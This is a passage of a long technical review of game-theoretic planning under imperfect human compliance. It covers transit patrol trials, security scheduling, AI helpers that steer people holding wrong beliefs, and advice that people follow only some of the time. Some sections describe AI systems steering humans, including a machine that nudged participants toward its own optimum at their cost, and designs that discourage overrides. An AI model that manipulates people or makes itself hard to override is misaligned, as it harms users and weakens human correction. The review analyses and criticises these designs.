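Without delays, about 11% of riders evaded under the original schedules. The jump to 74% probably comes from the same kind of tie that weakened other Stackelberg plans. Once a rider's chance of a check reaches 1.5%, further checks bring in no more money, so the best plan tends to leave many riders close to that threshold. If officers then miss a few checks, all of those riders start evading. Real riders don't know their odds this precisely, so evasion would probably rise more gradually.

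### Twenty-one days on the Blue Line

The field trial ran on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013 on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. Each day two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They followed schedules from the new planner on 11 days and schedules whose actions were all chosen with equal probability on the other 10. Nobody told them which kind they were following. Both kinds could recover from delays, because the sheriff's department advised against further tests of fixed schedules.

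The designers did not know how long delays on the leader's own side would last, so they used robust optimisation. They generated many versions of the model, each with five possible delays of up to 30 minutes, and computed the best plan for each. They then tested every plan on the other versions and used the one with the highest worst-case revenue.

| Average per 30 minutes | New planner | Uniform random |
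|---|---|---|
| Riders checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| All captures, including arrests | 15.5 | 9.6 |

The new planner's patrols caught over 60% more evaders than the random schedules did, mainly because they checked more people. About 16% of the riders checked under each kind of schedule were evading. The planner sent officers to busy trains and stations, while the random schedules often sent them to places with few riders. A random schedule weighted by passenger numbers might have done just as well. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test a plan that stationed officers at the busiest places.

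They report that the differences are statistically significant, but their test treats each half-hour as an independent sample, even though half-hours from the same patrol share the same two officers. The trial was also too short for riders to learn the patrol pattern, so it provides no evidence about deterrence.

Patrols often needed to recover from delays. Officers reported about one delay for every 50 minutes of patrol, lasting 12 minutes on average, and 18 of the 21 patrols had at least one. One of the three patrols without a delay ended after ten minutes with two arrests. Few fixed schedules would have remained workable under these conditions, although the estimates of how much revenue is saved by recovering from delays still come only from simulation.

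The officers could also ask for a new schedule when they thought their current location was a poor place to find evaders. They did this on 8 of the 10 days with random schedules and never with the new planner's schedules. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that officers follow a plan more readily when it looks sensible to them. Officers with random schedules also caught fewer evaders, even though they used their own judgement to ask for replacements.

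### A comparison with human schedulers

The sheriff's department normally makes its schedules by hand. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a separate one-day exercise that compared such a schedule with a computer-made one, this time for counter-terrorism patrols. Eighty security personnel covered ten stations, following the human-made schedule in the morning and the computer-made one in the afternoon. Both schedules provided 450 minutes of patrolling, with the same numbers of solo and joint patrols.

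Every half hour, security experts at each station, who didn't know which schedule was in use, rated 11 statements about security there. The computer-made schedule averaged higher on all 11, but the difference was statistically significant for only four, which were general statements about, for example, efficiency and the feeling of safety. Milind Tambe, who led the research, later said in a MIRI interview, *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, that the experts had rated the computer's schedules higher "with statistical significance", which is a stronger claim than the published result.

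The order may also have mattered, because by the afternoon the officers had already spent a morning patrolling the stations. The difference in effort is clearer, since the human schedulers needed a full day to produce one schedule, even though they simplified the task by giving every station 45 minutes. The program sent the most capable teams to the most important stations.

### How closely to direct a crew

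The computer-made schedule also specified which level of a station each team should patrol. The human schedulers had left this choice to the teams, and several teams ended up on the same level. More detailed instructions helped here because the teams could not easily coordinate among themselves.

PROTECT's first model for Boston gave the planner the widest choice of routes, but the designers dropped it partly because it seemed to micromanage the boat crews. An and colleagues add that it did not account for a crew's ability to watch several nearby targets at once. The later schedules name a patrol area and an activity, and let the crew decide how to move within the area.

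The dog patrols at Los Angeles airport went through a similar change. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that officers did not much like the first, very detailed schedules and preferred a looser version that left them room to respond to events.

In theory, a coarser plan can't beat the best detailed one, because the planner has fewer options. It can still do better in practice if crews carry it out more faithfully or use their freedom well. Neither project measured whether this happened. The Metro exercise suggests giving teams detailed orders where they would otherwise get in each other's way, and letting them decide the rest.

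### Letting staff edit the schedule

ARMOR's checkpoint program lets airport police force a checkpoint at a given time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. The designers added these options because police may have intelligence about a particular road that the program lacks.

Officers' edits can undo the schedule's randomness, as an example from Pita and colleagues shows. The program must place two checkpoints on three roads, and it picks roads A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on C, only A and B remain, so that day's schedule is no longer random. Forbidding C on one random day in ten lowers its coverage from 30% to 27%, which hardly matters, but if officers forbid it every day, C never has a checkpoint and an attacker who watches the roads will notice. ARMOR warns users who forbid a very likely combination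 or force a very unlikely one, but it does not stop them.

Staff rarely edited ARMOR's schedules, according to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues in their December 2009 article *Security Applications*. They give no count, but say the option to edit was important for winning the police's confidence. They also describe the effect of such edits on the underlying game as an open problem.

The air marshals' program, IRIS, lets staff change the finished schedule too. They can also change a single flight's value before the program computes the schedule. In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) say that staff rarely needed to change a flight's value, but do not say how often staff edited the finished schedules.

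If there are few recorded edits, staff may have been happy with the schedules, or officers may have made changes on patrol that the software did not record.

### Interruptions, overrides and non-compliance

People depart from a plan because something stops them, because they have information the planner lacks, or because they would rather do something else. The planner should respond differently in each case.

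To handle unavoidable interruptions, a planner needs an estimate of how often delays happen and instructions for what officers should do afterwards. The Metro planner has both, but it assumes that every ticket check is equally likely to cause a delay. In the trial, all the delays came from writing citations or helping people, so they were probably more common where there were more evaders. An opponent can also interrupt a patrol on purpose. Delle Fave and colleagues cite research on robot patrols in which an attacker stages one intrusion to draw a robot away from another. Officers also have to know that they can update a schedule without asking the dispatcher for a new one. In the Blue Line trial, it took them several days to understand this.

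When officers have good reason to override a schedule, they need a way to enter what they know into the planner. If police expect an attack on one terminal, they can raise the value assigned to it and have ARMOR compute a new schedule, which protects that terminal more while staying random. Editing the finished schedule is quicker and may be the only option in an emergency, but it either leaves the other patrol probabilities unchanged or shifts them without accounting for how an attacker might respond. A planner that allows such edits should therefore check them for patterns across many days, since repeating an otherwise harmless edit may be dangerous.

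Plain non-compliance is harder to plan for because it depends on the plan. A fixed chance of failure can represent officers who miss checks at random, but not officers who skip whatever they find dull or awkward. Before ARMOR, officers at Los Angeles airport had more freedom to choose which cars to search. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that once ARMOR took over much of that choice, airport employees faced more searches than they were used to. If officers had been sparing their colleagues, an attacker with a job at the airport could have exploited this. The article also reports that officers were enthusiastic about ARMOR, which airport officials had presented to them as a way to be more professional.

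Overrides and non-compliance can look the same to an observer. The officers who left quiet places on the Blue Line had a good reason if their job was to catch as many evaders as possible that day. But TRUSTS aims to maximise revenue from tickets as well as fines, and if officers never check the quiet stations, riders there have no reason to pay. No one can judge whether such a change is justified until the planner's goal is clearly stated.

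Delle Fave and colleagues suggest extending their model to officers who choose to depart from the schedule, which would require predicting which instructions people will follow. Their trial data could not support such a model because the app recorded a change only when an officer asked for a new schedule. A team that skipped a check without reporting it would have looked fully compliant.

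## A helper that commits to steer a mistaken partner

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI helper and a person who value the same outcomes but have different beliefs about what leads to them. The helper's beliefs are correct. The helper first commits to a policy, and the person then responds in the way that would be best if their own beliefs were true. The motivating example is a self-driving car whose driver overestimates the risk of an accident and can take the wheel at any time.

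### A nervous driver

Suppose a car can use three lanes and an accident deducts 100 points. The driver thinks accidents are 11 times as likely as they are.

| Lane | Value of a safe trip | True accident risk | True expected value | Value the driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 11 | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 8.5 | 0.5% | 8 | 3 |
| Slow | 5.1 | 0.1% | 5 | 4 |

The driver can take over and move to the slow lane, but this reduces each side's score by c points. If c is 2, the driver expects 4 − 2 = 2 points from taking over. They will therefore accept the middle lane, which they think is worth 3, but not the fast lane.

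The next table gives the true payoff for several kinds of helper.

| Helper | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum (the driver never interferes) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Informed, may randomise | 6.5 | 8.67 | 10 |
| Informed, one lane only | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Copies the driver's choice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Naive | 4.5 | 3 | 10 |

The naive helper assumes that the driver shares its beliefs, so it picks the fast lane and expects the driver not to take over. When the penalty for taking over, c, is 0.5 or 2 points, the driver takes over and moves to the slow lane. A helper that copies the driver's mistaken choice ends up in the same lane without a takeover, so it scores c points more. The naive helper scores higher only when c is at least 4, because the driver then leaves the car in the fast lane.

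The informed helper knows what the driver believes and chooses the best policy that the driver will tolerate. With c = 2, always using the middle lane gives 8 points. Committing to the fast lane a third of the time and the middle lane otherwise gives 8.67. A driver who knows only these probabilities expects 2 points from either leaving the car alone or taking over. The best mixed strategy makes the driver indifferent between the two, as it does the follower in the security games.

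### One reward and two models

Dimitrakakis and colleagues call the general version a multi-view decision process. At each step, the helper and the person see the current state s, choose actions at the same time, and receive the same reward ρ(s), which lies between 0 and 1. The helper believes that the next state follows the probabilities μ₁, which are correct, while the person believes in μ₂. For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, each side expects

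$$u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1}\rho(s_t)\Bigr]$$

where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The person picks the π₂ that maximises u₂, and the helper looks for the π₁ whose response gives the highest u₁.

The joint optimum is at least as good as the optimal informed commitment, because it lets the helper choose the person's actions too. The optimal informed commitment is at least as good as the naive one, because an informed helper could choose the naive policy. If the person can override the helper but incurs a penalty for doing so, the informed helper could also copy what the person would do, which would leave the person no reason to override. The optimal informed commitment is therefore at least as good as copying, while the naive one may be worse.

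The problem is still hard when the helper and its partner share a reward. Dimitrakakis and colleagues proved that any two-player, step-by-step game of this kind, even one with conflicting payoffs, can be rewritten as a multi-view process. The helper can't just play its part of the best joint plan, because a partner with wrong beliefs may respond as if they had a different goal.

### How far the helper can push

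The theory measures how much room the helper has to steer by its "influence". In a given state, this is the largest change in the probabilities of the next state that the helper can cause by switching actions:

$$I_{1,j}(s)=\max_{a_2,\,a_1,\,a_1'}\bigl\lVert\mu_j(\cdot\mid s,a_1,a_2)-\mu_j(\cdot\mid s,a_1',a_2)\bigr\rVert_1$$

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, so influence ranges from 0 to 2. The formula gives the helper's actual influence when j = 1 and the influence the person thinks the helper has when j = 2.

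Suppose the person responds to the naive policy in some mistaken way. The helper would gain Δ by switching to its own best reply to that behaviour, if the person didn't react to the switch. To stop the person from reacting, the helper can switch only part of the way. Let d₁ be the size of the full switch weighted by actual influence, d₂ its size weighted by perceived influence, and δ the margin by which the person prefers their current policy to any other. The helper can then gain at least

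$$\Delta-\frac{\gamma\,d_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{d_1}{d_2}$$

The last term describes how the helper steers the person. When the person underestimates the effects of the helper's actions, the helper can change its policy a lot before the person responds differently.

The formula gives a weak numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the simulations, it multiplies d₁ by 380, while the largest possible total reward is about 20. The margin δ also tends to be tiny in a long game, because it counts policies that differ only in some unimportant state. A related bound on the naive helper's loss becomes useless once the two models disagree by more than about 1.3 percentage points on the chance of an accident, because it then allows a total loss. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the work, found it hard to tell whether readers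 could learn anything non-trivial from the bounds.

### Planning from the last step

Finding the best commitment exactly is NP-hard, so Dimitrakakis and colleagues approximate it by backward induction, which starts at the final step and works towards the first. For each state at each step, the procedure is:

1. Take the value of every possible next state, once as the helper sees it and once as the person sees it. The previous round of calculation has already supplied both.
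2. For every pair of actions, add the current reward to the discounted average of those next values. Using μ₁ gives the helper's value Q₁, and using μ₂ gives the person's value Q₂.
3. For each action that the person could take, find the helper's best probabilities under which the person prefers that action.
4. Keep the best of these solutions, record both sides' values and move one step back.

Step 3 is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly:

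$$\max_{\pi_1}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\,Q_1(a_1,a_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\bigl[Q_2(a_1,a_2)-Q_2(a_1,\hat a_2)\bigr]\ge 0\ \text{ for every }\hat a_2$$

For the nervous driver with c = 2, the program for "leave the car alone" returns the mixture of lanes worth 8.67, and the program for "take over" returns only 3, so the helper chooses the mixture worth 8.67. The constraint allows ties between the driver's actions, on the assumption that the driver breaks them in the helper's favor.

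The method makes only limited use of commitment. A helper might do best by promising a slow lane later if the driver leaves the car alone now. Once the driver has done so, the fast lane looks better. Backward induction picks whatever is best from that point on, so it excludes any promise the helper would later want to break. The best policy can depend on which states the pair has already visited, but the algorithm ignores this history. The reviewers also complained that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to come close to the optimum.

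### Highways and shelters

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the helpers in two simulated "intervention games" of 100 steps each. In these games, the person can override the AI, but doing so incurs a penalty that reduces the shared reward.

The first is a highway where faster lanes are riskier and the human overestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of up to 50. In the second, the pair look for food on a grid of 25 squares and maintain a shelter that may collapse. The human overestimates how likely moves are to go wrong, especially diagonal ones.

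In both games, all three versions of the informed helper did considerably better than both the naive helper and the human's own policy. Randomising helped only slightly. Every helper came close to the joint optimum when the human's error was small. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive helper did worse than a simulation in which both sides followed the human's mistaken model. As with the nervous driver, this happened because the human overrode the AI to get the policy they wanted, and the pair incurred a penalty each time.

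Increasing the penalty for overrides brought the informed and naive helpers closer to the optimum because the human interfered less. The highway results don't isolate the effect of this penalty, since the same setting also changed the penalty for driving slowly. The food game varied only the override penalty. In both games, the AI was right by construction, so discouraging overrides could only prevent human mistakes. The results therefore don't justify making a real system hard to override, because its user will sometimes know better than the system.

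### A human who sees only the next move

The simulated human chose optimally given mistaken beliefs about the world. Allowing noisy choices changes which commitment is best. If the nervous driver follows quantal response with λ = 1 and c is 2, they take control half the time when the helper uses the mixture of lanes, and the expected payoff falls from 8.67 to 5.83. If the helper always uses the middle lane, the driver takes control 27% of the time and the expected payoff is 6.66.

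The human also knew the AI's whole policy in advance. Dimitrakakis and colleagues defend this as the point a person reaches after gradually adapting to the AI. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, object that people can often see what a machine is about to do but not its entire policy. This matters most when the helper randomises. A driver who can see which lane the car has picked will take over every time it picks the fast one, which lowers the mixture's payoff to 6.33, while always using the middle lane still gives 8.

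In their alternative, the machine proposes one action at a time, and the human either allows it or overrides it at a cost. The human optimistically expects the machine to do what they want from the next step on. They override if the proposed action seems worse than their own choice by more than the cost of overriding. The machine isn't given the human's beliefs or override cost at the start, and narrows them down from which proposals the human rejects.

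In one simulation, a person wants a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person values immediate rewards so highly that they take the wheel when the shop is close, and later regret it. The car can't prevent this if taking over requires very little effort, and it can use the shortest route if taking over requires a lot. At levels of effort in between, the car tries the shortest route, gets overridden, and learns to take a detour that is two steps longer but stays away from the shop. The person accepts the detour because saving two steps isn't worth the effort of taking over.

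Çelikok and colleagues also reran the food-and-shelter game without telling the machine what the human believed. The machine inferred the human's model within about ten of the 100 steps, and beat both the naive machine and the human's own policy. When they gave the human the correct model and the machine the wrong one, the naive machine did very badly because the human kept overriding it, while the learning machine soon performed about as well as the human. This second test matters because the earlier model assumed that the AI was right. The learning machine succeeded when the penalty for overriding was low, but a human facing a higher penalty would have let more of its errors pass.

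A helper may not need a very accurate picture of the person. Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (*Multi-view Sequential Games*, 2017) found that a helper could be useful even with inaccurate beliefs about the human's model. But all these humans were simulated, and Çelikok and colleagues' machine started with a list of possible humans that included the true one. Real people also change, as ten people did in a tracking task described in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, where they switched between being active and passive. The program's estimate of how much they cared about their position took about 15 seconds to level off after they became active and fell rapidly when they became passive.

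A helper could also try to correct the person's beliefs instead of working around them. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* starts from the observation that people often misjudge what a robot can do and partly adapt as they watch it. The robot can therefore choose actions that reveal its abilities. But this can take too long. In an example from Çelikok and colleagues, a rover has a good sensor that its human partner distrusts. Repeated measurements from a distance would eventually convince the human, but they could take longer than driving up to every rock.

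### Sixty people and a moving bar

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with people, and report 20 online participants in each. A participant moved a cursor left or right to set a number h between −1 and 1, while a program set its own number m. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost at that moment, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. Participants couldn't see m or the machine's cost. The costs were

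$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125},\qquad c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$$

so the two sides' interests were neither identical nor opposed. The table gives the outcomes that theory predicts under different machine strategies, with costs calculated from these formulas.

| Predicted outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
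| Machine holds still (Nash equilibrium) | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine reacts at once (human leads) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine replies to the human's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's own optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting it held m at −0.2, and the human's best reply is h = −0.2. At the fastest, it immediately set m = h, which makes the human's cost 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, lowest at h = 0.2. As the machine sped up, people's choices moved from h = −0.2 to h = 0.2. The faster machine in effect made the human the leader, and the human's cost fell.

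In the other two experiments, the machine followed a fixed rule during each 20-second trial and adjusted it between trials. The rule set m as a function of h, so the machine committed to a way of reacting and the human then found the best reply. In the second experiment, the machine shifted its rule slightly in every other trial, measured how far the human moved in response, and chose the rule that would be best if the human kept reacting that way. After ten rounds, both sides' ways of reacting were close to the prediction in the table's third row. This outcome helped the human and hurt the machine, because the human's way of reacting changed along with the rule.

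The third machine didn't try to predict the human's reactions. It used the rule m = Lh for one trial and a slightly steeper rule for the next, compared its own cost in the two, and changed L in the direction that lowered it. In theory, a human who best-responds to L chooses

$$h=\frac{22L-10}{35L^2-50L+75}$$

The machine starts by copying the human (L = 1), and the human's best response is then h = 0.2. The machine's target is h = 0, which the human will choose if L = 5/11. At that value of L, moving the cursor away from 0 in either direction makes the bar grow, so the human does best by staying at 0. The human's cost is then 0.096 instead of 0.080, and the human can't see why the lower cost is no longer available.

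People moved from about 0.2 towards 0, and the machine's cost fell close to its minimum. Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference between people's final choices and the machine's optimum. This is weak evidence of an exact match, because their test statistics suggest that this experiment had about ten participants, not 20. With 20, their reported t-value of 2.1 would give a P-value just under 0.05, but they report 0.07. The evidence for steering is stronger, because it worked again with a different starting rule, with nine different targets for the machine, and with cost functions of another shape.

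The human was worse off only compared with the start of the experiment. Their final cost of 0.096 was a fifth higher than the starting 0.080, but a third lower than the 0.144 they would have had with a machine that held still. Someone who had used only the final version might have thought it quite helpful.

### When best response is a fair assumption

People came much closer to a best response here than in the patrol games, where they had to weigh rewards, penalties and probabilities, often without learning the outcomes until the end. Chasnov's participants had only one number to adjust, and they could try a position, see the result at once and undo it without penalty, so they didn't need to calculate anything. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) reports a similar result for movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game,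 in which pairs of players mostly settled on the Nash equilibrium.

This partly answers Çelikok and colleagues' objection. People can best-respond to a policy they have never seen if it stays the same long enough and they see its effects immediately. The nervous driver gets no such feedback. If the true accident risk were one in 100,000 trips and the driver believed it was 11 in 100,000, they would need about 27,000 safe trips before their belief began to look implausible. The people who responded well in Chasnov's experiments didn't need correct beliefs, because the screen showed them their cost. Those experiments therefore don't test Dimitrakakis and colleagues' assumption that people choose well given wrong beliefs.

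In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with the human and the machine each choosing up to two numbers, and with 30 people in each condition. As the machine adapted faster, people again moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the outcome in which the human leads. Some participants saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle. Others also saw the cost of nearby positions, shown as a patch of shaded dots around the cursor. The extra information moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them.

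The dots showed the cost of nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. This was misleading when the machine was about to react, and someone who trusted the dots would overlook their own influence on it. However, the comparison is flawed because the program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the dots. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, it also reacted 2.5 times more slowly with the dots, which would itself push people towards the Nash equilibrium.

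### Steering towards whose goal

A machine can use similar probing to find out what a person wants. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes games in which a human and a machine shared a cost that only the human could see, shown as the size of a circle on a screen. In the simplest game, the cost was ½h² + ½m², where h was the human's action and m was the machine's. The machine knew only the two actions. It first held m at its current guess and recorded the human's reply as its new estimate of the best h. It then let m rise and fall with h, so that the human could drag m towards a better value while shrinking the circle. The machine took the resulting m as its next guess. If the human replies perfectly, the error in m halves each round once the estimate of h is right.

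The estimates converged on the true minimum from all eight starting points, with ten people at each, and in three larger versions of the game, with 20 people each. The experimenters removed anyone who failed an attention check five times in a row, which favours careful responders. The main limitation, as Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenters chose the cost. They suggest testing the method on exoskeletons, where researchers can measure the cost as the energy a person uses in walking.

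On the screen, this task looked much like Chasnov's third experiment. In both, participants tried to make a shape as small as possible while a machine changed its rule between trials. The machine in this task ended up at the human's optimum, while Chasnov's ended up at its own. An observer couldn't tell the two machines apart just by seeing that people responded sensibly. Counting overrides wouldn't help either, because a successful helper and a successful manipulator both choose policies that people leave alone. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that limits on the algorithm may be necessary when a machine's goals conflict with people's.

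Whether steering helps depends on whose goal the machine serves, and someone has to check this by looking at its objective or at how people fare by their own standards. In the doughnut example, the person had asked for help with eating healthily and would later regret stopping at the shop. The same detour would be manipulation if the restaurant had paid for it. Another check is to tell people the reason for the steering. Someone who wants help resisting doughnuts might still accept the detour. The participants in Chasnov's third experiment would have had reason to object to a rule that worsened their outcomes to improve the machine's.

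An easy override limits the damage when the machine is wrong or serves someone else. With c = 2, the nervous driver never accepts a policy that seems more than 2 points worse than their own choice. If the driver is right about accidents, they therefore lose at most 2 points on a trip by leaving the car alone. The same limit restricts a good helper, which is why the informed helper with c = 0.5 reaches only 6.5 of a possible 10. Chasnov's participants had no override. They could choose h, but they could not stop the machine from changing its rule.

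## Advice that people follow only some of the time

Many assistants can only make recommendations, and they often can't tell why a person ignored one. In the nervous driver example, a planner could at least model the reason, which was a mistaken belief about accidents. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) work out what to recommend when an adviser knows only how often people follow its advice and what they do otherwise.

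### A mixture of advice and habit

In their model, the adviser is the leader and commits to a recommendation for every situation. The person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would have done without help. The policy that the person carries out is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{actual}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{advice}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{habit}}$$

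Ordinary planning assumes that θ is 1, but real values can be much lower. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%.

To find the best advice, the planner solves a modified decision process in which every recommendation is a gamble. The recommended action happens with probability θ and the habitual one with probability 1 − θ, and the planner averages the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state accordingly. Standard methods can solve this modified process as easily as the original. If h(s) is the person's habitual action in state s, the value of that state is

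$$V(s)=\theta\max_a Q(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,Q\bigl(s,h(s)\bigr),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where r is the immediate reward, P the chance of reaching each next state and γ the discount factor.

The adviser controls only the first term of V, so it should recommend the action with the highest Q. The risk that the person will ignore later recommendations affects which action that is, because it lowers the value of the states an action leads to, but the risk that they will ignore this one doesn't. If decisions don't affect one another, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, the best advice is the same at every adherence level above zero.

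Advice that accounts for how often the person will follow it never does worse on average than the person's habit, because the adviser can always recommend the habit, but advice that assumes the person will always follow it can do worse.

### Two forks in a road

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate the problem with a two-step example. At the first fork, going left ends the task with 0.5 points, and going right leads to a second fork, where left loses a point and right wins one. The best plan is to go right twice, for 1 point. An inexperienced user goes left at the first fork and would choose at random if they reached the second.

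Suppose the assistant suggests going right both times, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α, which is the adherence level under another name. At the second fork, a user who accepts gets 1 and a user who doesn't gets 0 on average, so arriving there is worth α. The user gets there with probability α and otherwise takes the 0.5, for an expected return of

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2$$

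This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and ½, and is lowest, at 0.4375, when α = ¼. Without advice, the user never reaches the fork where their habits are bad. Following the first suggestion takes them there, but they often ignore the second, which they need more.

An assistant that plans for α compares the 0.5 points on the left with the α points on the right. If α is below ½, it suggests going left or says nothing. The table gives the expected return for that assistant and for the one that always suggests going right. The last column is for a user who decides once, at the start, whether to follow all the advice or none of it.

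| Chance of accepting (α) | Always suggests right | Plans for α | Always suggests right, user decides once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the ordinary advice helps at every α above zero. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that, in general, the best plan is also the best advice if people either follow it throughout or ignore it throughout. The ordinary advice can do harm when people start a plan and then drop it. An assistant might therefore help more by explaining the whole plan at the start and asking whether the user is willing to finish it than by getting them to accept a few more suggestions. Their model can't represent this effect because it takes θ as given.

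### How rare lapses can become expensive

At the two forks, the wrong advice never loses more than 0.0625 points. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that, for any adherence level below 100%, the advice that would be optimal under perfect adherence can leave people arbitrarily worse off than no advice in some tasks.

Their proof uses a task with five states, which they suggest reading as a doctor's choice between a familiar treatment and a new one. The familiar treatment leads to a good outcome worth 1 point in every later period. The new treatment leads to the same outcome and adds 0.1 points along the way, but only if the doctor follows it up correctly. The doctor's habitual follow-up leads to a permanent outcome worth nothing. Compared with leaving the doctor alone, recommending the new treatment and the correct follow-up changes the expected total by

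$$\theta\left[0.1\,\gamma-(1-\theta)\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the small bonus, and the second is the chance of a lapse times the value of the good outcome. With γ = 0.99, the good outcome is worth 98 points. A doctor who follows 99% of recommendations loses 0.87 points on average by receiving this advice, and one who follows 95% loses about 4.6. The advice helps on average only if the doctor follows more than about 99.9% of recommendations. As γ approaches 1, the good outcome's value grows without limit while the bonus never exceeds 0.1, so even very rare lapses can make the average loss arbitrarily large.

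The published version of the advice also recommends a wrong move in a state that the doctor isn't expected to reach. This mistake roughly doubles the loss when the bonus is small, but the result doesn't depend on it, and the formula above leaves it out.

The losses were smaller in simulations of two more ordinary problems than in the task built for the proof. In the first, an operator decides each period whether to repair a machine that is wearing out. If the operator habitually never repairs it, advice designed without considering how often the operator follows it lowers the return by up to 13.3% compared with the best advice. If the operator habitually repairs the machine once it breaks, the loss is at most 4%. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose. The loss is up to 6.5% if the doctor habitually gives a low dose to everyone, up to 1% if the habit is a medium dose,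 and less than 0.1% if it is a high dose. The optimal plan gives high doses to the sickest patients, so a doctor who habitually gives high doses does no harm by ignoring the advice for those patients.

In these problems, the ordinary advice was still best when adherence was high enough. The threshold was 88% for the operator who never repairs the machine, and 82%, 51% and 20% for the three dosing habits. An adviser therefore needs to know the habit as well as the adherence level.

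### Overestimating and underestimating adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that an adviser who knows only a range for θ gets the best guaranteed result by planning for the lowest value in that range. The adviser therefore needs only a lower bound, which makes this problem much easier than the Coast Guard's choice of λ, where careful and careless attackers called for different precautions. If people follow more advice than the adviser planned for, the result can only improve, and it is never worse than the result of the habit.

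Dieckow and Murena used simulations to test how an assistant performs when its estimates about the user are wrong. The simulated users crossed a grid to reach a target worth 1 point and lost 0.01 points per step, but landmarks attracted or repelled them. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept suggestions. With correct estimates, across 20 random sets of landmark preferences, advice that took the user into account had a higher and steadier return than advice that ignored the user. The difference was largest for users who rarely accepted suggestions.

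Underestimating adherence can reduce the return more than overestimating it. At the two forks, an assistant that mistakes a user with α = 0.25 for a compliant one lowers the return from 0.5 to 0.44. An assistant that mistakes a user with α = 0.75 for a stubborn one says nothing, and the user gets 0.5 instead of 0.69. The second loss is three times as large, but only the first mistake leaves the user worse off than without an assistant. A developer whose first duty is to avoid harm therefore has good reason to plan for low adherence, although the assistant will then miss some chances to help.

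### Whether errors depend on the stakes

If people follow advice at a fixed adherence level, they ignore vital advice as often as trivial advice, whereas under quantal response they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The two assumptions can lead to opposite policies.

Suppose an assistant can commit to one of two plans, and the person and the assistant share the payoff. Plan A yields 10 if the person acts correctly and 0 if not. Plan B yields 8 if the person acts correctly and 7 if not.

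| Model of the person | Errors under A | Errors under B | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate, 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.00 | 7.90 |
| Fixed error rate, 25% | 25% | 25% | 7.50 | 7.75 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.1 | 27% | 48% | 7.31 | 7.52 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.5 | 0.7% | 38% | 9.93 | 7.62 |

If people err at a fixed rate, plan B is better once that rate exceeds 22%. Under quantal response, plan B is better only if λ is below about 0.11, which is equivalent to 1.1 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the experiments that Wu and colleagues collected, λ was between 4 and 16 on that scale, so a planner who trusts quantal response will choose plan A for almost anyone.

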